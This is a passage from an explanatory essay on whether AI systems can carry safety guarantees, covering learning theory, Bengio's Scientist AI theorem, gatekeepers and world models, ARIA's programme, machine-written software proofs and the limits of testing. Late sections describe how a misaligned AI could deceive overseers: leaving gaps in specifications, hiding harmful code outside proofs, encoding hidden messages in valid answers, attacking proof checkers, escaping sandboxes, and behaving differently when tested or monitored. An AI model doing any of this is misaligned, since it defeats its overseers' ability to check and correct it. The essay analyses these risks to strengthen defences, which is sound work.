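These forecasts are the closest AI developers have come to the metallurgist's position. A developer who recorded the errors in past forecasts could use them to set a margin of error and guarantee that a new model's average loss would fall within it. The guarantee would hold only if the trend continued at the new model's size and users' text resembled the test text.

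We can infer very little about rare behaviour from such a guarantee. Guide Labs' forecast of Steerling's loss was off by 0.11. Suppose a model does something terrible on one word in a million, and its loss on that word is 10 higher than it should be. This raises the average loss by 0.00001, about 11,000 times smaller than the forecast error.

Strategic behaviour might not affect the training loss. A model like the one Arvan imagined, which tells the truth only until it gains power, can have the same loss as an honest one. Forecasts are also harder when developers use reinforcement learning, because the model's actions help determine the data it learns from.

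Simon and colleagues don't claim to have solved this. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to worst-case bounds, and they expect their mechanics to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals to psychology. They hope their mechanics will give interpretability firmer foundations, for example by defining precisely what a feature is. Some people point out that decades of work have not produced a theory, and Simon and colleagues reply that the most interesting networks are recent and that major sciences usually take decades to develop.

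### How data shapes what a network learns

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a theory that predicts more than average loss. They argue that patterns in the training data determine which internal structures a network develops, and that these structures determine what it does in new situations. Most alignment methods change the data or feedback a model learns from, so developers program the model indirectly, without knowing what program will result.

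Part of their argument uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades. It measures a solution's complexity by how precisely the weights must be set. In the one-weight network, w must be within √ε of 2 to bring the loss below ε. Demanding a loss 100 times smaller therefore makes the range of acceptable weights 10 times narrower.

The same is true of the two-weight network trained on one example, since only the sum of the weights matters. With a second example, both weights have to be right, so demanding a loss 100 times smaller makes acceptable pairs 100 times rarer. In the theory, the volume of weights with a loss below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. λ is ½ in the first two cases and 1 in the third. A solution with a lower λ is simpler, even if the network has just as many weights.

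The theory then considers Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. After n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a shortcut's, but a λ 10 higher. After 1,000 examples, its accuracy counts 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 in its favor and its complexity counts 10 × log 1,000 ≈ 69 against it, so the shortcut is preferred. After 100,000 examples, the accuracy counts 1,000 and the complexity only 115, so the accurate solution is preferred. The preference switches at about 9,100 examples.

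Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that aligned behaviour will often be the complex solution, because human values have many exceptions. Even if the data specified those values perfectly, training might still produce a simpler rule that works almost as well. The formula describes Bayesian inference, but developers use gradient descent, so researchers have to test whether it applies.

### Memorising tasks or learning a general method

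*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on transformers with 2.65 million parameters. Each model read up to 15 examples of a hidden rule and predicted the next answer. In a simple version of the task, a model would see that 1 gives 2.1 and 3 gives 5.9, then predict roughly 4 for an input of 2. The real rules each combined eight numbers and came from a fixed list that the researchers could make longer or shorter.

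A model can solve this by memorising the list and working out which rule is in use, or by learning a general method for fitting a rule to examples. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but the general method also works for rules that aren't on the list.

Models trained on up to 128 rules ended up memorising them, while those trained on 362 or more learned the general method. With 182 or 256 rules, the result was in between. Models trained on 16 to 128 rules first moved towards the general method and then away from it, so they got worse at unfamiliar rules as training continued. A developer who watched only the training loss would have missed this decline.

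One explanation from the formula is that training favours the general method early because it is simpler, and the more accurate solution later. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the finished models and found that memorising became more complex than the general method at about the list length where this reversal began.

However, the formula also implies that models should always end up memorising eventually, and above 362 rules they never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest the models may have been too small or the training too short, but they don't know. The estimated complexity of memorising also stopped rising above 32 rules, which surprised them. Earlier researchers had already observed the reversal, and the theory didn't predict the thresholds of 128 and 362. The theory is therefore a promising explanation of a known result, but it's still far from letting a developer calculate how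 much data will make a particular model honest.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but they still think developers should pursue it. They point out that engineers built steam engines by tinkering until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to choose a training process that is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to AI agents. In July 2026 Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, announced a formal safety argument for the Scientist AI in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

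The core of the design is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Wiblin compares it to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three main requirements for training it:

1. The data separate facts from claims. A website's claim that the Earth is flat becomes "this website said that the Earth is flat", so the predictor can learn why people say things without learning to say them itself.
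2. The training objective, J, measures how far the predictor, Q, is from the Bayesian posterior, P. These are the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of possible explanations, favouring simple ones, and updating on a fixed dataset. J is zero if Q = P and positive otherwise.
3. Nothing in training may reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, if its forecast of a bank failure causes a run on the bank, the developers can't reward it for having been right.

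The third requirement is meant to make the predictor "disinterested". It may predict the consequences of its answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer some consequences to others.

A separate program, the guardrail, uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing each answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit, even with the guardrail. To be dangerous, a predictor would usually have to underestimate the risk many times.

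### What the theorem proves

The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar values of J. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The bound holds because training multiplies the dangerous fraction in each band by at most C. That fraction is therefore at most C × R in every band, so the average over the bands can't exceed C × R either.

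This has the right form for a guarantee, because it bounds the chance of failure. But nobody has calculated C or R for a real system, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The proof doesn't use the rule against rewarding consequences. That rule is a reason to expect C to be small, since it leaves training with no direct signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. But those predictors could still share a feature that training happens to favour.

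To explain why R should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to miss the danger 100 times for each of them. If each of these 10,000 mistakes had a 1% chance and they were independent, the probability of making them all would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

This example is meant as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example's result depends almost entirely on independence, as it did for the two hydraulic pumps. The weights of a neural network affect many answers at once, so one fault could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of the predictors in a band had that fault, R would be at least 1%.

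Such a fault could be simple. The guardrail compares the risk of harm with and without an answer, so if a predictor gave the same estimate in both cases, the guardrail would always calculate zero added risk and never withhold anything. Bengio and colleagues require training to include many questions of this kind, which should penalise the fault. But they acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common than they expect if the relevant errors barely affect the loss. Singular learning theory gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because simple solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights.

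Researchers could test the claim that R is small by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but a search that found none would not prove it.

### Objections to the safety argument

One objection that Bengio and colleagues discuss is that a capable predictor might develop a hidden goal even though nothing in training rewards it. They reply that the theorem already covers this case, because the predictor would still have to make a coordinated pattern of errors to cause harm. This reply is fair only if C and R are small.

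Another objection is that a predictor's answers may not reflect its internal reasoning. The design partly addresses this by having the predictor state its intermediate reasoning in sentences and assign each one a probability. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might still contain information that never appears in these sentences.

A third objection is that useful AI has to act, for example by running experiments. Under the proposal, ordinary software that people can inspect would do any planning, and the predictor would check proposed actions. The proposal doesn't yet include a safety case for such an agent, and the theorem doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor. Someone could use the predictor's scientific answers to make a dangerous agent more capable, even if the predictor had no goals of its own.

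The theorem also measures danger by the ideal reasoner's probabilities, not by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a predictor that causes it may not count as dangerous. A further assumption is that the ideal reasoner would be safe behind the guardrail. That isn't guaranteed, because small risks from many answers could add up to a large one.

Much of the design also hasn't been built yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but don't provide a finished algorithm. Bengio sounded more confident in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, saying he was more convinced than ever that people could build "completely trustworthy" machines. The paper's claim is narrower and covers a single predictor and harms that people have specified in advance.

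## Can designed software carry the guarantee for a trained system?

Designed software can guarantee some things about a trained system by controlling what the system can do. A gatekeeper is checkable software that allows an AI system's proposed action only if there is a proof that the action meets a specification. Bengio's guardrail is similar but relies on a trained predictor to estimate the risk. If people write and check the gatekeeper's rules themselves, the guarantee doesn't require trusting any neural network, though it still requires an accurate description of whatever the action affects. Nobody has such a description for people or for most of biology.

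Developers can also have a trained system write ordinary software, then check the software instead of the system that wrote it. This approach has advanced much faster than gatekeepers, because a program is far easier to describe exactly than a person or a virus.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out a general framework for such guarantees, with three components. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. If the verifier can establish that an output is acceptable, nobody has to understand the network that produced it.

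The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: a group of people judges the system | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
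| Verifier (0–10) | 1: informal tests | 8: a search of possible cases that shows how much it has left uncovered | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A strong verifier can't make up for a poor world model, because its proofs apply only to the world as the model describes it.

Some specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. "The car never hits anyone" is fairly easy to state, but nobody can define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. If the car relies on a camera and a neural network to find pedestrians, a proof about the whole car still has to assume something about how often the network misses one.

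### A gatekeeper for a water tank

Suppose a tank must never hold more than 10 units of water. At each step, an AI proposes adding u units, or draining some if u is negative. Rain adds up to another 0.5 units, which nobody controls. The gatekeeper follows this rule:

```
if level + u + 0.5 <= 10: carry out u
otherwise: drain 0.5
```

If the level starts at 10 or below, it will never go above 10:

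- If the gatekeeper allows u, the new level is at most level + u + 0.5, which the gatekeeper has just checked is no more than 10.
- If it refuses, the tank loses 0.5 and gains at most 0.5, so the level doesn't rise. (A tank with less than 0.5 in it simply empties, then gains at most 0.5.)

Every step therefore ends at 10 or below, so the next one also starts at 10 or below. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chose u, so it holds whether the proposals come from a language model, a random number generator or someone deliberately trying to flood the building.

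The world model here is the claim that rain adds at most 0.5. Suppose a storm adds 1 when the level is 9.5 and the AI proposes adding nothing. The gatekeeper calculates 9.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 10 and allows it, but the level rises to 10.5. If the AI proposes adding nothing again, the gatekeeper blocks the proposal and drains 0.5, but with another unit of rain the level still reaches 11. The proof is valid, but its assumption about the rain was false.

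Designers can protect against this with a monitor that compares the model with what happens. After each step, it can calculate the rainfall from the change in the tank's level. If it finds an inflow of 1 when the tank is less than half full, people have time to respond. But if the first heavy rain falls when the level is 9.5, the monitor detects it too late.

The designers could also assume a larger inflow, but then the AI could use less of the tank. To allow for 0.5 units of rain, the gatekeeper never lets the AI fill the tank above 9.5, which wastes 5% of its capacity in dry weather. Allowing for 1 unit would waste 10%, and the fallback would have to drain 1 unit instead of 0.5. In general, the gatekeeper has to block a larger number of useful actions when the designers know less about the world.

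The fallback also has to be safe. If the drain could remove only 0.3 units, the level could rise from 10 to 10.2 after a refusal. A chatbot can usually refuse to answer without causing much harm, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers need a backup controller that can take over from any position the gatekeeper allows.

Even when the world model is right, the gatekeeper enforces only the written specification. The AI could empty the tank by proposing to drain it at every step, because the specification has no minimum level.

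Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing explicitly for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε. For a tank, they could use rainfall records, much as bridge engineers use surveys of trucks.

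### Can anyone model biology or people?

Critics of the framework doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the most serious dangers. One of them, Andrew Dickson, uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to show how little a proof about software can cover. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributed about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80% of the risk.

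Dickson is especially sceptical about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues' paper gives the example of an AI that would verify, for any given genetic sequence, that the risk of harm stays below a cautious limit. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone would mean simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Modellers would also need data on the body's initial state. Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

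Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular open-source tool for testing software, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He also objected that a world model only moves the problem from showing that the AI is safe to showing that the model matches reality.

Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which could be enough for a proof. The proof may not need exact initial conditions either. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any protein a virus makes could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to synthesise the virus if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

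Ammann's proposal is much more modest than simulating a body, but she accepts that it is too hard for now. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson points out that someone could instead use a gene-editing tool to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, argues that people can prove limits on a system's behaviour without simulating it. He gives the example of a weight bouncing on an ideal spring. Its energy, E, never changes, and this limits how far it can move from the centre:

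distance ≤ √(2E/k)

where k is the stiffness of the spring. If E is 4 and k is 2, the weight never moves more than 2 units away, however long it bounces. This works because a simple equation describes the spring, and nobody knows of a comparable equation for a person or a large neural network. Omohundro accepts that an intelligent system's behaviour will probably be hard to predict in detail. He wants engineers to build infrastructure that refuses an AI's requests unless the AI proves that they obey set rules.

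Dalrymple and colleagues suggest dealing with people in a similar way, by allowing for everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose a pedestrian can move at no more than 3 metres per second. A car that stays more than 3 metres from the pedestrian's current position for the next second can't hit them in that time, whatever they decide to do. This approach doesn't help much with advice. After reading a chatbot's answer, a person could do almost anything, including something terrible, so a gatekeeper that allowed for every possible reaction would block every answer.

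Ammann agrees that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She thinks it suits power grids, supply chains and other systems people already understand well. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates tend to cite these narrow cases when discussing whether the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of powerful general AI when arguing that it is needed.

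Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as it can in many of the most worrying scenarios. But the AI's knowledge might be in weights that nobody can read. A safety proof also has to cover every harmful plan, while an attacker needs only one that works. They have a better answer to the charge of moving the problem, which is that any approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Anyone who looks at the tank's gatekeeper, for example, can see the figure of 0.5 and ask where it came from.

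Another objection is that verified systems won't be able to compete. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written or verified software at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will still use it and need to manage its risks. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses, and that securing critical infrastructure would limit the harm that any dangerous AI could do. This is a good argument for protecting infrastructure such as power grids, but it doesn't make a gatekeeper attractive to a company whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot.

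### ARIA changes its plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this framework since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the programme's machine-learning work, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explained the decision in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. A specialised team seemed to him much less valuable than before, because he expected general-purpose models to soon have many of the skills the team was supposed to develop.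 He thought he would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA decided to spend the money on tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis that ARIA published in May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds a political reason for changing course. Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers in time to matter had "become less likely", so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems that people put behind it, whereas a verified power grid is harder to attack even if the attacker's AI has no gatekeeper.

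The programme is starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet. A good precedent is an earlier American military research programme, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

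ARIA is still pursuing the control of physical systems. The new thesis describes systems in which a main controller does the work, a monitor watches it and a backup takes over if necessary. It also describes neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that establishes a property and is much easier to check than to find. For the tank, it is enough to show that no permitted step can take the level above 10. For a power grid, engineers might need a quantity that keeps falling until the grid is stable, and its formula may be too complicated to write by hand. A neural network could learn the formula, and a verifier could then check that the quantity falls at every step. Because the verifier would be checking a neural network, the usual limits on network size would still apply.

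Ammann lists trust in AI agents among the open questions. The programme assumes that agents can do much of the modelling and proving without anyone trusting them blindly, but she writes that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She adds that it's uncertain whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

### Separate AI services

In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services instead of a single agent with long-term goals. One service might design a circuit and another test it, and neither would need goals beyond its own task. Dalrymple and colleagues note that safety is often easier to define for a particular task than for a general assistant. People can check a circuit without knowing the goals of the service that designed it.

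Services that are safe separately may not be safe together. Suppose two AI systems can each add water to the same tank, and each has its own copy of the gatekeeper. The level is 9, and both systems propose adding 0.4. Each gatekeeper calculates 9 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 9.9 and allows it, but together they could raise the level to

9 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 10.3

Each gatekeeper relied on the assumption that only rain would add water. To fix this, engineers have to give each service a limit that accounts for the others, and prove that the combined limits are safe. This is manageable for two pumps but much harder for thousands of services that write software and send instructions to one another.

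Someone can also turn separate services back into an agent. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can ask a tool for the best next action, have a robot carry it out, and repeat. A few lines of code would be enough. The separation Drexler describes therefore protects people only as long as whoever runs the services maintains it.

### Turning a network into code

Another option is to use a trained network to discover a method, then replace the network with readable code. Suppose a small network reads a string of 0s and 1s, one at a time, and has learned to report whether the number of 1s is odd. It keeps a single internal number, which is always close to either 0.2 or 0.9. When the network reads a 0, this number stays where it is. When it reads a 1, it switches to the other value. The whole method fits in a few lines:

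```
odd = false
for each bit:
    if bit = 1: odd = not odd
```

We can prove that this program is right for strings of any length, because it is right for the empty string, and if it is right so far, it stays right after the next bit. The network might fail on a very long string if small errors built up in its internal number, but that doesn't matter once the developer replaces it with the program. An explanation that doesn't quite match a network is normally a problem, but here the developer only needs the program to be correct.

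In 2024 Eric Michaud and colleagues automated this process and tried it on 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers. Their method produced working code for 32 of them. These tasks have exact answers and the networks were tiny, so the result provides little evidence about converting a language model. Omohundro thinks people can often extract the behaviour needed for one task from a much more general system. If so, developers could replace networks with code in the parts of a system where errors matter most and keep networks elsewhere.

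Developers can also skip the small network and ask a language model to write the program. The model remains opaque, but people can read the code it writes and analyse it with proof checkers.

### How a proof checker deals with an untrusted author

A proof checker is a program that checks whether every step in a formal proof follows from the rules of logic, no matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models. If a model makes up a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

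For example, suppose a program stores a list of ten numbers in positions 0 to 9. A bug might make it read position 10 and get whatever is next in memory, perhaps part of a password. To prove that this can't happen, the programmer has to show that the position is between 0 and 9 every time the program reads from the list. The checker can confirm this for all inputs at once.

Users don't always have to write the specification themselves. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter issue, describes a prototype that automatically attaches a condition to every dangerous operation. The language model has to prove that its code meets the condition before each operation. The prototype was tested on file access. An attacker might ask a website for "../passwords", where the two dots mean "go up one folder", to get at files outside the public folder. Code that GPT-4 wrote in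 the usual way could have this weakness, while the code from the prototype provably did not. The prototype is in effect a gatekeeper for software. Pérez-Acle's results on gatekeeping imply that it may have to refuse some safe programs, but the model can write a different one.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Until recently, proofs about real software took years of expert work. The best-known example, the operating system core seL4, took about 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Libraries are code that other programs use for tasks such as reading images or decompressing files.

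The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd or damaged inputs and watches for crashes. It does this through entry points, small test programs that pass each input to part of the library. Claude's proofs replace the sample of inputs with all of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact scope:

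- The proofs cover 239 entry points across the 123 libraries.
- They apply to every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
- They show that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code).
- They assume that the program runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

The number of inputs smaller than 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it sometimes had to fix the code before it could prove anything.

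The proofs don't show that the libraries work correctly. A program could meet this specification and still turn every photograph black or accept every forged signature. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the entry points never use, or programs that run several threads (sequences of instructions) at once.

The guarantee also depends on the processor. Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But most servers and laptops don't use RISC-V chips, and compiling a library for another kind of processor gives different machine code, which would need a new proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof for a program compiled for x86, which is much more common than RISC-V but harder to model. So far the announcement covers one program, and human experts guided the AI models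 that worked on the proof.

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion. Reading 180 million lines at one line a second, without a break, would take more than five years. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem, because people only need to understand the checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

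### Errors outside the proof

People who rely on a verified program still have to trust several things that the proof doesn't cover. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, lists the logic, the program that checks the proof and the specification. It also warns about the software that translates a readable theorem into the checker's own language. An error in that software could result in a valid proof of the wrong statement, though it couldn't make the checker accept a contradiction.

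AI agents wrote lean-zip, a verified version of a widely used compression program. According to a post on kirancodes.me, the proofs covered compressing and decompressing data, but not the part that opens an archive. That part read a size from the file and reserved that much memory without checking whether the size made sense, so a false size could make it reserve far too much. There was another flaw in the runtime of Lean, the language in which the program and its proofs were written. The proofs assume that the runtime works correctly.

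Specifications can be wrong as well. Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, published a formal specification of ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported that one formula in the specification used the wrong rounding constant. Symbolic Software is in a dispute with Cryspen, but anyone can compare the formula with the standard. Verification against a specification with such an error would accept a program that follows the faulty formula and might reject one that follows the standard.

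In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but their examples support them. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who used a couple of short prompts to have Claude describe a piece of software formally and look for problems, which produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the software is correct.

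Older software makes this harder because much of its specification was never formally written down. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to have AI mass-produce verified replacements for popular programs, because what those programs are supposed to do is partly recorded in decades of emails and bug reports. A replacement could meet a new specification and still break something that users rely on.

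### A verified program from an unverified author

A misaligned AI could deliberately leave gaps in a specification that an honest author would leave only by accident. It could also put harmful behaviour in code it knows the proof doesn't cover, such as the part of lean-zip that opened archives. The risk is greatest if the same AI writes the program, the specification and the proof. For example, it might define a payment system as safe if no account ever goes below zero, and leave out whether the money reaches the right person. The proof checker would accept this. People, or at least a separate system, therefore need to write or review the specification. Reviewing it is much less work than reading the proof, but mistakes are easiest to miss there.

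A capable AI might also look for a flaw in the proof checker. The checker is small enough for people to study closely, and they can run the same proof through several independently written checkers. These precautions make an attack much harder but don't rule it out.

Even a correct answer can carry a hidden message. Suppose an AI produces delivery schedules, and each day 1,024 schedules meet the specification. The AI can send 10 bits by choosing one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Over 100 days it can send 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, to another AI that knows the code. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only one possible. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If many answers are acceptable, the gatekeeper could limit the AI's choice among them.

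Proofs about a program also guarantee little about its effects on other systems. A commenter in the debate over Dickson's essay imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to an old database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, a proof would need a model of every server the program might contact. The programmer could instead prevent the program from contacting any server, but many useful programs need to do so.

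The AI that wrote the program can still act in other ways, for instance by giving its developers misleading advice. Verified software does make some harmful actions harder. If the sandbox that confines an AI has no memory errors, the AI can't use one to escape. But the same methods can improve harmful software, for example by proving that a hacking tool never crashes.

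## Can testing replace understanding?

Testing can put an upper bound on how often a system fails, even when nobody knows how it works, as long as failures are fairly common. But rarer failures take more tests to detect, so testing alone can't establish the very low failure rates required of dangerous systems. AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Developers therefore combine tests with forecasts, monitoring and limits on use. Some set out the full argument that a system is safe enough to use in a document called a safety case.

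### How much a clean record proves

Earlier examples used the rule that n random tests without a failure limit the failure rate to about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To derive it, let p be the failure rate and set the chance that n independent runs all succeed to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

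A tester who wants 99% confidence has to use 4.6/n instead. If one test fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n. These are small changes, and the limit depends mostly on the number of tests.

For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, n has to be 3 billion hours. One aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly that many hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about 340 years.

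Two papers argued that testing alone cannot show that software is extremely reliable. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and watches a system run for t hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of lasting another t hours.

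Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough, because each remaining bug is usually rarer than the last and takes longer to find. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, removing six bugs from a program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years, which matches the earlier figure only by coincidence.

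Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run a million prompts at once. But even if all million answers are acceptable, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 3 in a million. A service that people use a billion times a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with that result. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion clean tests.

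Somebody also has to judge the answers. At a minute each, 3 billion answers would take one person about 5,700 years without a break. Another AI model can grade them much faster, and it doesn't have to catch every failure. If it misses half of all failures at random, the limit on the failure rate only doubles, to 6/n. But if it always misses one kind of failure, the tests put no limit on how often that kind happens.

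### What the limit assumes

The figure of 3/n depends on four assumptions, and AI systems can violate all of them:

- **The tests resemble real use.** Suppose 1% of real use consists of long tasks that never appear in the tests. The model might fail on every one of them, so a million clean tests would support a limit of only about 1%.
- **The trials are independent.** If a million tests are really 1,000 prompts, each reworded 1,000 times, they may be worth little more than 1,000 tests. The limit is then closer to 3 in 1,000.
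- **The system stays the same.** A developer who retrains a model, or gives it new tools, can't simply carry over the old result.
- **The system doesn't act differently when tested.** A flight computer has no way to recognise a test, but a language model may find clues in its prompt.

Evidence against the last assumption has been growing. As described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which telling a newer Anthropic model that its behaviour was being measured cut its rate of cheating on one task from 34% to 7%.

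Models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, reported that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. They also reported that a model's beliefs about what was being tested mattered more than knowing it was a test. A developer therefore can't correct test results by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse.

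Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of a million tests, only 10,000 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the limit rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests set no limit.

Developers can also monitor a model while people use it, often by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

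### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A test that records only "pass" or "fail" discards information about how likely a model is to fail. A model might refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured this chance for each prompt in a test set and used the highest values to forecast how high it would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

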